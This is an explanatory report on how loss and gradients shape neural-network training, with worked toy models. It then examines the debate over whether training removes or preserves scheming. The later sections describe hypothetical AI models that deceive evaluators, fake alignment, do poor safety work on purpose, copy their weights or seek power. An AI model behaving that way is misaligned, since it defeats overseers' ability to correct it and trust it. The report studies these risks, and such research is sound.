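# Loss on outputs, gradients through internals: what each contributes to arguments about AI training

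## How a training step uses the loss and the gradient

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions or trillions of weights. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure that changes them in small steps until the network's answers on a large collection of examples come close to the answers the developers want.

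The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's answers are, and developers usually compute it from the answers alone. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Developers compute it by working backward through the inside of the network. So how a network reaches its answers usually doesn't affect its loss, but it strongly affects how training then changes the weights.

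How a training step uses the loss and the gradient matters for a dispute about the safety of advanced AI. Some researchers worry about scheming, also known as deceptive alignment, in which a model might behave well in training so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. Optimists answer that gradients run through the whole network and would dismantle such a plan. Critics answer that an honest model and a scheming one get the same loss, so training cannot separate them. Both sides start from true facts about the training procedure, which is simple enough to write out in full.

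### Outputs, loss and gradient descent

Here x is an input, θ is all the weights together, and f(x) is the network's output for x, which may be a number, a class, or the next piece of a text. The training data are pairs of an input x and a target y. When the outputs are numbers, a usual loss for one pair is half the squared difference, ½(f(x) − y)², and the loss on the data is the sum over all pairs. This loss depends on the network only through its outputs on the training inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) state formally in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the cost on a finite dataset depends only on the function's values at the data points, so functions that agree there have the same cost however much they differ elsewhere.

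A zero-loss solution is any setting of the weights that gives the right output on all the training data, however the network computes it. Large networks usually have many such solutions, which can give different outputs on inputs outside the training data. There is a separate body of evidence on why training reaches one solution rather than another.

Training lowers the loss by moving every weight a short distance against its entry in the gradient:

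new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If η is small enough, the step is sure to lower the loss on the training data. This is because, as the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows, the loss falls to a first approximation by η times the sum of the squared gradient entries, which cannot be negative. Using the whole dataset for each step would take too much computation, so developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step on a small random sample. Nearly all training in deep learning uses SGD or a close relative.

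The gradient describes only how the loss responds to tiny changes in the weights. If raising a weight a little raises the loss, then lowering it a little lowers the loss by about the same amount. The step does not depend on what the loss would be after a large change in the weights.

In this report, the path is the sequence of weight settings that training passes through, and the endpoint is the setting where it stops.

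### The chain-rule split

A weight affects the loss only by affecting outputs. If moving a weight by one unit moves the output by 3, and moving the output by one unit moves the loss by 2, then moving the weight by one unit moves the loss by 6. This is the chain rule of calculus. Applied to every training example and added up, it gives

gradient entry for weight w = sum over examples of [ ∂loss/∂f(x) ] × [ ∂f(x)/∂w ]

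The left-hand bracket is the error signal, which is how the loss changes with the output. For the squared loss, it is f(x) − y, the prediction minus the target. The right-hand bracket is the sensitivity, which is how the output changes with the weight. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with a row for every output and a column for every weight.

The error signal depends only on the output and the target, so it would stay the same if the network were replaced with an entirely different one that returned the same outputs. The sensitivity of the output to a weight depends on the values of the other weights, which internal units are active for that input, and how the layers connect. The gradient is the product of the error signal and the sensitivity, so one of its factors depends directly on the network's internals and the other depends on them only through the output.

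If every error signal is zero, every term in the sum is zero, so the gradient is zero whatever happens inside the network. Gradient descent then leaves all the weights unchanged, including those that drive internal activity with no effect on the scored outputs. The gradient can also be zero when the errors are large, either because the sensitivities are zero or because the contributions of different examples cancel.

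So two networks with identical outputs can receive different updates. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If all the weights coming into the unit are multiplied by 10 and all the weights going out are divided by 10, the network still computes the same function. But its output is now less sensitive to changes in each incoming weight, because that weight acts through outgoing weights a tenth of their former size.

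*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) uses this fact by rescaling a ReLU network before training, so that it computes the same function but starts at a better point for gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the rescaled network reached the same accuracy in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. Bad rescalings harm training, and extreme ones can make both training and the final network arbitrarily poor. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes optimisers that rescaling does not affect at all. One of them, Path-SGD, measures the size of a step by the products of weights along each route from input to output instead of by the weights themselves. The dependence on this feature of the internals therefore comes from plain gradient descent, and a developer could in principle choose a rule without it.

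### How training on one input changes the output on another

Suppose SGD takes a single step on one example x, with error signal e. Each weight moves by −η × e × (sensitivity of f(x) to that weight). Now feed in some other input x′. Its output has changed as well, because it runs through the same weights, and to first order the change is

change in f(x′) = −η × e × K(x′, x)

where K(x′, x) is the sum, over all weights, of the sensitivity of f(x′) times the sensitivity of f(x). Jacot and colleagues named K the neural tangent kernel. If the two inputs rely on the same weights in the same direction, K is large and positive, and the output on x′ moves along with the output on x. If they rely on separate weights, K is zero and the step on x leaves x′ alone.

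The kernel K allows a network to learn about inputs outside its training data. Through it, the network's internals also affect behaviour that no one has scored. The error signal at x sets how strong the update is, but K determines which other inputs it affects, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* points out that K does not depend on the loss function. The same textbook notes that good results on those other inputs are not guaranteed. A small enough step always lowers the loss on the training data, but it may raise the loss on a separate test set.

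For language models, the formula has the same structure, with one extra factor that converts a change in the network's raw scores into a change in probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses the formula to quantify how training on one prompt shifts the response to another. It analyzes only the first token of the response (a token is a word or a fragment of one), because the calculation for whole sequences is much more complicated.

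The formula holds for one small step, and K itself changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant throughout training in a network whose layers are infinitely wide, so the whole course of training can be solved in advance. That result applies only partly to real networks. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that when K is frozen, the hidden layers barely change from their random starting state, so the network learns no new internal features, and learning features is much of what makes deep learning work. How much K changes in practice varies. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies the split to language models, reports that in its examples the similarity between inputs that K measures stayed fairly stable while the error term changed.

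A network's first update can predict what it will later learn. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, studies how a "student" network picks up a "teacher" network's traits from data that contain no reference to them. In a small test case, the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, and the student then trains only to match some spare outputs of the teacher on random noise. The student still classifies digits well above chance, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher. Before any training, Madl computed the student's first update from the Jacobian and the output errors, and measured how closely it pointed in the direction in which the teacher had moved. This measure predicted the later transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The method relies on the weights moving little, and it did not work for traits tied to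 a single token in pretrained language models, because there the transfer did not depend on the starting weights.

### Two networks that start as the same function

A model with four weights is enough to show the split at work, and every number in it can be checked by hand. Let

f(x1, x2) = a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2

Each input passes through two weights in a row, and the function depends only on the products a1·b1 and a2·b2, called the effective weights. The training data consist of one example, the input (1, 1) with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Any effective weights that add up to 1 therefore give zero loss, including (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2).

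Network P starts with all four weights at 0.316, the square root of 0.1. Network Q starts with a1 = 0.1, b1 = 1 and a2 = b2 = 0.316. Both have effective weights of 0.1 and 0.1, so they give the same output on every input. On (1, 1), both return 0.2 and have an error signal of −0.8.

P and Q differ in how sensitive their outputs are to each weight. The sensitivity of the output to a1 is b1, and the sensitivity to b1 is a1, because the two weights are multiplied together. In P all four sensitivities are 0.316. In Q the sensitivity is 1 to a1 and 0.1 to b1. For the training input (1, 1) and the new input (1, 0), the kernel K is a1² + b1², which is 0.2 in P and 1.01 in Q. The error signal is the same in both, but one step on the training example with η = 0.01 raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.0016 in P and by 0.0081 in Q, about five times as much.

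With very small steps, training becomes a smooth motion, and we can work out where each network ends up. The remaining error is r = 1 − f(1, 1). The weight a1 grows at the rate r·b1, and b1 grows at the rate r·a1. The squares a1² and b1² therefore both change at the rate 2·r·a1·b1, so b1² − a1² stays constant throughout training. It is 0 in P and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 in Q. The difference is also constant for the second pair of weights, where it is 0 in both networks.

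The rest is algebra. The difference of squares factors into (b1 − a1)(b1 + a1). The sum a1 + b1 grows at the rate r times itself, and so does a2 + b2, which means that by any given moment both sums have grown by the same factor g. Because the product (b1 − a1)(b1 + a1) stays fixed, b1 − a1 must have shrunk by that same factor g. The effective weight is a quarter of (a1 + b1)² minus (b1 − a1)². For P this makes both effective weights 0.1·g², and they add up to 1 when g² = 5, at (0.50, 0.50). For Q the sum starts at 1.1 and the difference at 0.9, so the effective weights are

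first: (1.21·g² − 0.81/g²) / 4
second: 0.1·g²

They add up to 1 when g² is about 2.67, which puts Q at (0.73, 0.27).

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights a1, b1, a2, b2 | 0.316, 0.316, 0.316, 0.316 | 0.1, 1, 0.316, 0.316 |
| Starting function | 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 | 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 |
| Conserved difference b1² − a1² | 0 | 0.99 |
| Final weights a1, b1, a2, b2 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.62, 1.17, 0.52, 0.52 |
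| Final function | 0.50·x1 + 0.50·x2 | 0.73·x1 + 0.27·x2 |
| Final output on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Final output on (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Both endpoints have zero loss, so both gradients are now zero and more training on the same example will change neither network. The loss on the data is the same for P and Q at the start and at the end. They differed in the path they took, which depended on how each network split the same function between its weights. Adding a second training example, with input (1, 0) and target 0.5, would make (0.5, 0.5) the only function with zero loss. Q would then have to end there too, although its internal difference of 0.99 would remain.

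The same quantity is conserved in a much larger class of networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that for networks with linear or ReLU units, training with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the sum of squared incoming weights and the sum of squared outgoing weights at every hidden unit. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives a formula for how far this conservation fails for other kinds of units. Steps of ordinary size also change this difference slightly. In the model above, each step multiplies it by 1 − η²r², so with η = 0.01 the first step reduces Q's difference of 0.99 by less than one part in ten thousand.

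The effect also appears in trained neural networks. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved a close relative of the four-weight model exactly, then trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. They varied the relative size of the weights in the two layers but kept the products the same, so the starting function did not change. The hidden units lined up closely with the teacher's when the second layer had the larger weights, which makes the first layer learn faster, but did not line up at all when the first layer had the larger weights.

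### Text prediction never reaches zero loss

Zero loss is an idealisation, and language models are some way from it. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. It reaches zero only if the model gives that token a probability of 1 every time, and text is not that predictable.

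If a phrase continues with token A seven times out of ten and with token B three times, the best possible prediction is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and its average loss is about 0.61. The error signal for each token's raw score is its predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. The signals are therefore −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B when A comes next, and +0.7 for A and −0.7 for B when B comes next. Over seven A's and three B's these cancel exactly, so the gradient over the whole dataset is zero. Each example still produces a nonzero gradient, and SGD uses small samples in which the cancellation is incomplete, so the weights keep moving.

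Published figures show how far the best models' loss is from zero. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this loss as a common yardstick of progress. The post's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, note that OpenAI measured 13 models on held-out material from its own codebase, and that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. These are losses on material kept out of training. The loss on the training text can be lower where a model has memorised it, though a model that sees most of its text only once or a few times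 has little chance to do so.

An argument that starts from "at zero loss the gradient vanishes" therefore describes a limit that pretraining does not reach. The limit can be a good approximation for particular inputs, though. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.999, the error signal on that token is −0.001, and the example barely moves the weights.

### Reinforcement learning and weight decay

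After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). There is often no correct next token to compare with, so a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives the model's response a reward. The policy gradient turns rewards into weight changes. For each response, the training algorithm computes how the logarithm of the response's probability changes with every weight, multiplies by the reward, and moves the weights in that direction. As in pretraining, the chain rule splits this calculation into a push on the raw scores and the sensitivities of those scores to the weights. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the response earns a reward of 1, the push on that token's raw score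 is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, which depends only on the output probabilities and the reward. The sensitivities, which depend on the internals, then spread the push over the weights. The reward comes from outside the model, so nobody needs to differentiate the grader. Developers often subtract an average reward first, so that a typical response produces no push, much like an example with zero error. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends its analysis to GRPO, a widely used method of this type, and to training on examples and on preferences between pairs of responses.

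Weight decay is a term that developers add to the training rule to pull all weights steadily towards zero, regardless of the outputs. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) writes it in the standard form, in which each weight moves at the rate −(gradient) − λ × (weight), where λ is a small positive number. The extra term acts even when every error signal is zero, so a weight that has no influence on any scored output still shrinks. It also breaks the conservation law, because the difference of squares now fades at the rate 2λ. As a result, a1 and b1 become equal in Q too, but the effective weights of P and Q stay different. With weak decay, Q first reaches (0.73, 0.27) and then drifts slowly to about (0.75, 0.25), a little further from P. Decay does not favour an even split, because among balanced networks of this kind, every split of the total between two positive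 effective weights has the same sum of squared weights. The output on (1, 1) settles at 1 − λ, slightly below the target, where a small remaining error signal balances the decay.

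## The optimist argument that gradients reach hidden plans

The best-known version of the optimist argument comes from "AI is easy to control", a November 2023 essay by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Two months before the essay appeared, Pope had won a $50,000 prize for another essay, which argued against the idea that AI will suddenly turn away from human values as it grows more capable, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

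Pope and Belrose discuss an AI that secretly plans to kill someone. They write that "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely" to happen again, because training can dismantle the circuits behind the plot and rebuild them into ones that improve performance (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). A circuit is a group of weights and units that together carry out one piece of computation.

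"Notice" is a figure of speech meaning that a training step changes any weight in the plot if that would lower the loss, whether or not a developer knows the plot exists. The argument is that a network has a limited number of weights, and a plot that does nothing for the task uses some that could help with it.

Pope and Belrose contrast this with raising children. Parents and teachers can offer rewards, punishments and role models, but they cannot calculate which changes to a child's synapses would produce the behaviour they want, and children sometimes rebel and do the opposite. Most people turn out reasonably well anyway. Developers can calculate this for every weight in a model, so Pope and Belrose expect AI to be easier to shape than people are.

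### What "white box" means

The essay calls AI systems "white boxes", and several readers took this to mean that people can understand their internals. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that there is a huge gap between having the weights and knowing what they do. Pope answered in the comments that the point was about control and had almost nothing to do with understanding. Pope argued that optimisation with access to the weights controls a system better than optimisation from outside, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works.

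Byrnes suggested that everyone drop the term and agree on two facts. The first is that explaining why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work. The second is that developers can read every weight of the model and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. Pope and Belrose's argument needs only the second fact, because the chain rule gives correct gradients even for a network that nobody understands.

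Byrnes also argued that the essay relies on features of current language models and would not carry over to an AI that learns continuously, as a brain does. Belrose flatly denied this in a reply under Byrnes's post, saying the argument applies wherever developers align the system with some kind of white-box optimisation, rather than only with incentives or carefully worded prompts. Belrose is right about the mechanism, since any training that differentiates through the network has the sensitivity factor in its updates. But the error signal also depends on which outputs developers score and how, which can differ greatly between designs.

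### Why gradient descent leaves little slack

Beren Millidge makes a more detailed case for the power of gradients in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI company Conjecture. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical in which part of a network steers the whole network's updates towards that part's own objective and away from low loss. Millidge argues that such a part probably could not form or last under an ideal form of gradient descent.

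The main reason to think gradients reach hidden plans is that gradient descent updates every weight at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. Suppose the useful part of a network turns the input 1 into the correct answer 1 through a single weight c = 1. A hostile circuit adds to this output through three weights in a row, one from the input (1), one inside the circuit (1) and one to the output (0.5). It adds 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the network returns 1.5 and the error is 0.5. The gradient for each of the three weights is the error times the product of the other two, which gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weights to 0.975, 0.975 and 0.45, and the circuit's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.43. All three weights shrink in the same step, and none of them can prevent the others from being updated.

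The useful weight c also moves, because lowering it brings the output closer to 1. If this is the only training example and the steps are very small, training stops when the useful weight contributes about 0.76 and the hostile circuit about 0.24, which add up to 1. The gradient has reached every weight, but the circuit remains at half strength. With a second example, in which the circuit receives no input and the right answer is still 1, the only way to fit both is c = 1 and a hostile contribution of zero. Training reaches this solution by cutting the circuit's link to the output, while the circuit's other two weights settle at about 0.87. So a gradient can reach a circuit without removing it, and in this case removal depends on training data that separate the circuit's contribution from the useful one.

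Millidge next argues that each gradient step follows the steepest way down, which rules out trade-offs where one part of the network gets worse while another improves. Random search allows them. Take a loss of ½u² + ½p², where u = 1 is a fault in the useful part of the network and p = 0.2 is the size of a parasitic circuit. The loss is 0.52. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks both numbers, to 0.9 and 0.18. Suppose instead that a random mutation changes u to 0.8 and p to 0.3. The loss falls to 0.365, so a procedure that keeps any improvement will keep this mutation, although the parasitic circuit has grown by half. Genetic algorithms, which copy networks with random changes and retain the best performers, work roughly this way, and Millidge expects gradient hackers to show up much more clearly under them.

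This is also why optimists reject comparisons with evolution, which critics often use to argue that training produces minds with unintended goals. A commenter under Soares's post notes that evolution clears out junk, but slowly, because it cannot evaluate each part locally. Gradient descent, by contrast, reuses weights so readily that networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, replies that evolution had white-box access to our architecture too. That stretches the term, because although natural selection changes genes directly, it acts on how many offspring an organism leaves and doesn't compute how changing each gene would affect that number.

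Gradient descent also doesn't protect a circuit for having lowered the loss in the past or for being about to lower it later. (This is only approximately true of common optimisers, which keep a running average of recent gradients.) And because gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, a circuit can't protect itself by making its removal raise the loss. Suppose a hostile circuit is wired so that the loss would jump if its weights shrank. A procedure that tests each change before keeping it would try the smaller weights, find the higher loss and go back. Gradient descent would shrink the weights anyway, because the slope points that way, and the loss would jump. According to Millidge, later steps then optimise away the consequences. They might, but restoring the circuit's old weights would also lower the loss, and the argument doesn't establish which would happen.

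Millidge acknowledges limits to the case. It rests on reasoning and on failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand, and those failures may only show a lack of inventiveness. Real training differs from the ideal in several engineering details, some of which could leave room for gradient hacking, though developers could inspect most of them without understanding the network. The claim also covers only training on data that the model cannot influence. In reinforcement learning, a model's own responses become its training data, which creates another way for gradient hacking to occur. This exception matters more now than it did in January 2023, because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

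Millidge's argument is also limited to circuits that make the outputs worse. A scheming model produces the outputs developers want, so it has no need to steer its gradients. Against such a model, the optimist can argue only that training would gain more by using the plan's weights for something else. Whether gradients would convert those weights when the plan changes no scored output is a separate question, with its own theory and experiments. Byrnes's remark that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it bears on that question.

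Some critics accept much of this argument. Sam Marks, a researcher who commented under Byrnes's post, agrees that access to the weights is an advantage over the human case and that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects. Marks also agrees that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a model to retain thinking that doesn't directly help it get high reward, but goes no further, because a schemer's thinking might help it get high reward.

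### Reward as a multiplier

An optimist account of reinforcement learning from 2022 also emphasises updates. It argues that people who describe a trained agent as trying to maximise reward, as they often do, confuse the training signal with the model's aims. In the policy gradient, reward is a number that multiplies an update, and nothing in the formula gives the model a desire for reward. If a coding model earns a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests, the step strengthens the computations that wrote the program.

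Such a desire could still arise if computations about reward were already active in the model and helped produce the rewarded answers, because the gradient step would strengthen them along with everything else that contributed. This seemed unlikely for agents trained from random weights, which have no concept of reward when training begins. But pretraining exposes language models to the ideas of reward and graders many times, and proponents of the account now accept that this makes the outcome more likely.

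In an example from Marks, a human presses a thumbs-up button during fine-tuning exactly when they are happy, and the model knows about the button. The reward is the same whether the model comes to value happy humans or pressed buttons. Marks thinks it is not obvious which it will value, because both are simple ideas for a model that knows a lot about the world. The account of reward as a multiplier doesn't settle the question either. The error signal does not distinguish the two cases, so on this account the answer depends on the computations the model already has, and therefore on the sensitivities.

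### Why training might never build the plan

Optimists also think that training is unlikely to form a hidden plan that gradients would need to dismantle. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond to a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reasons that far more hidden goals than honest ones are compatible with good performance in training. They parody this reasoning by using it to predict that neural networks never generalise, and they also discuss inductive bias.

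The essay argues that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, whereas scheming seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue that it is no longer in a test. The essay concludes that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

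Belrose and Pope present these points as a brief preview of a longer treatment, which is weak support for such a low number. The point about depth has also become weaker since 2024. Developers now train models to reason at length in text before they answer, so a chain of if-then steps no longer has to fit into a single pass through the layers.

In the exchange under Soares's post, Pope also argues that a model would become aligned well before it could destroy civilisation, because human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decision-making. The original essay adds, in passages that Samin quotes, that values must be fairly simple because children learn them within a few years, and that an AI that learns morality first will want to help keep itself moral as it grows more powerful.

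Soares thinks this argument confuses knowing what humans want with caring about it. Pope denies this and says the argument is about which features a model's decisions come to depend on. Samin doubts that early values would last in any case, and sees no reason for training to carry over the goals of older algorithms as it produces more general problem-solving ones inside the network. An optimist can answer that gradient descent changes existing weights by small amounts, so new algorithms have to develop from the old ones and from the network's early values. The argument then depends heavily on the path training takes, and it needs evidence on how much early training determines later stages.

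### Goals as patterns of behaviour

The counting-arguments essay also questions whether the idea of a hidden goal is coherent. Carlsmith describes a common picture in which a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope call the view behind this picture goal realism. They defend goal reductionism, on which a goal is a way of summarising a pattern of behaviour. On their view, a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe the result as the pursuit of a goal.

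Belrose and Pope give two reasons. First, they quote Millidge's argument that an engine fully separate from its goal is inefficient, because it has to store information relevant to every goal it might be given and cannot specialise in the one it has. Second, an objective inside a system need not describe what the system does. In their example, a language model proposes N plans for a hospital operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Increasing N does not make this planner skilled at avoiding lawsuits, because the extra search turns up odd plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery.

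The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since in the frog's world snapping at either yields the same meals. Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no further fact about the frog's aim to determine. In their view, evolution and SGD only need to produce systems that behave well in all the scenarios they are likely to encounter, which is easier, and such a system is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

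The reductionist view also makes goals predictable. Belrose and Pope treat nearly all training as imitation of some data. This includes basic reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates its better-than-expected responses and moves away from the worse ones. If the data show the pursuit of a goal, a model that has learned the data well will show it too. Belrose and Pope admit that training data contain many conflicting patterns, and that which ones dominate in unfamiliar situations is an open question.

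### Where the premises support each other and where they conflict

The optimist case therefore contains three premises, which make claims about different things and which optimists seldom separate.

| Premise | What it is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients reach every circuit that contributes to the loss | The path | What happens to circuits that leave the scored outputs unchanged |
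| SGD favours solutions that generalise well | The endpoint | Whether good generalisation extends to situations unlike any in training |
| A goal is nothing over and above a pattern of behaviour | What counts as a safe model | Whether good behaviour in training continues elsewhere |

The premises about gradients and generalisation support each other. Gradients cannot remove a plan that remains at zero loss, but a preference for solutions that generalise can address this if it means that training never headed towards a plan. That preference is explained in part by the fact that gradients reach the model's internals. A circuit starts small, and gradient descent strengthens it only while doing so lowers the loss, so a plan would have to help lower the loss from the start.

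Samin's main objection is that a hidden plan might itself lower the loss. An agent that has an unrelated goal, and understands that it needs a high score to pursue that goal, will score highly. Gradient descent will then improve its ability to score without changing its goal. Because the circuitry behind the plan lowers the loss, the gradients that were supposed to expose the plan will help preserve it.

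Goal reductionism fits badly with the claim that gradients reach hidden plans. The passage about the murder plot assumes that a model can have a plan in its circuits that its behaviour does not show. If there are no goals behind behaviour, there is no hidden plan for gradients to dismantle. It is also harder to explain why access to the weights matters so much. Training from outside that produced the same behaviour in every situation would give an equally good result, and the only advantage of gradients would be producing that behaviour more easily and reliably.

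A reductionist can accept that a network contains circuits which compute "this is probably a test" and switch its behaviour accordingly, without calling the result a true goal. Belrose and Pope allow for this in a footnote, where they say that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in its behaviour "in some possible scenario". A hidden plan is then a disposition to act differently in a situation that training did not include. For example, whether the frog snaps at flies or at dots matters a good deal when it is among drifting black pellets. On this reading, good behaviour in training does not rule out a hidden plan, so reductionism gives no reassurance without the premise about generalisation.

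That premise is also in tension with reductionism. A reductionist can accept that networks prefer smooth functions, because that claim is about behaviour. But the claim that scheming takes too many steps for a shallow network treats scheming as a real internal computation that takes some number of steps.

Marks's largest worry is that developers reward what looks good to human evaluators, which is not always what the evaluators want. A model could then raise its score with subtle errors that they miss. If the reward is systematically higher for looking good than for being good, Marks writes, "good priors won't save us". The error signal itself would be wrong, and even accurate gradients would only make the model better at looking good. Marks considers stopping training before the model learns to deceive its overseers, but asks for a stronger argument that its alignment would be robust enough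 by then. Pope's claim that values come first is the most obvious candidate. But the early stages of training, when Pope expects values to form, would give little warning of the problem, because a model can learn to trick its evaluators only once it is capable enough to do it well.

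## The critic argument that training cannot tell apart models that behave alike

Marks worries about developers who reward the wrong thing, but the critics' main argument applies even to developers who reward exactly the right thing. Suppose the graders make no mistakes and the training tasks are as varied as anyone could want. An honest model scores well because it wants what the developers want, and a schemer scores equally well because it has worked out what they want and expects to gain by acting accordingly. The two models have the same loss because the loss depends only on the outputs.

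Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, compares the schemer to a student at an etiquette school who cares only about eating pop rocks, a fizzing candy. If the student keeps eating them in class, punishment will slowly wear down the craving. A student who thinks ahead will behave perfectly, graduate early and eat pop rocks for the rest of their life. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger calls schemers and aligned models "behaviorally indistinguishable during training". Hubinger thinks schemers account for most of the existential risk from AI and are the default outcome of machine learning.

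Varied training data can correct many unintended goals. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin around corrects this behaviour because running right then earns less reward. Varied data would not correct a schemer, which knows that the developers want the coin and fetches it wherever it lies. Xu adds that harder examples might even favour schemers, since such examples reward a better understanding of what the developers want. Hubinger extends the argument to models that keep learning after release by defining training as everything that happens before the model could first do irreversible harm.

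If the conclusion is only about finished models, the argument needs only the premise that the loss depends on outputs alone. Showing that training cannot tell apart two models that behave alike requires more than this premise, because training follows the gradient, and networks with the same outputs can receive different updates unless every error signal is zero. Xu avoids this problem by considering the limit of zero loss, which real training only approaches.

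Samin objects that a hidden goal survives because it motivates high scores, and goes on to make a stronger claim. If a capable enough agent earns the same reward whatever its goal, Samin concludes, there is no optimisation pressure on that goal at all. This conclusion depends on the gradient through the model's internals as well as on the output-only loss. It assumes that the scored outputs are not at all sensitive to the weights that encode the goal, which would be false if those weights also served other functions.

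### Motivations that earn the same reward

Scheming is one case of a broader problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that what developers train for has no simple, predictable relationship to the preferences that form inside an AI. The book's online supplement gives a reason, which a commenter quotes under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." On this view, a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly, and many different goals could produce that behavior.

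Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They point out that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. However, people have long experience of coworkers, very few of whom turn out to be poisoners, and nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than their overseers. Like other optimists, Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution and instead liken gradient descent to the way a brain learns. A person raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably come to condemn it too. That is good evidence that training shapes values, though people also learn to profess rules they do not accept.

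Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn the critics' observation into a method. They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions, such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To predict which motivations will last, they draw a causal graph from the model's actions, through reward, to the pattern's influence after deployment. In their simplified graph, three kinds of motivation would do the most to bring about their own selection.

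| Motivation | What the model pursues | What it is likely to do once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward itself, or something else closely tied to being selected | Continue to follow whatever incentives it meets locally |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that being selected will help it reach | Try to gain lasting power |
| A kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together earn full reward | Depends on the mixture; it may act much as it did in training |

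When the reward is flawed, this list excludes the motivation developers intended, because a model that follows instructions earns less reward than one that exploits the flaw. The other three are also only approximately tied. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer might give up some influence to copy its weights elsewhere or to do poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real chance to seize power. Developers can separate some of the types by credibly offering high reward for harmful behaviour. A pure reward-seeker behaves harmfully to get the reward, while a model that cares about its influence after deployment keeps behaving well to hide its aims.

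Mallen and Shlegeris choose among motivations that score about equally by using implicit priors, meaning every influence other than selection on behaviour. Counting the possible motivations favours schemers, while a preference for speed favours models that skip the extra reasoning scheming requires. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal and needs no such reasoning. Habits from pretraining matter too. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried the exploit. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says this model leaves out an AI's own reflection on its goals, which might be the dominant influence.

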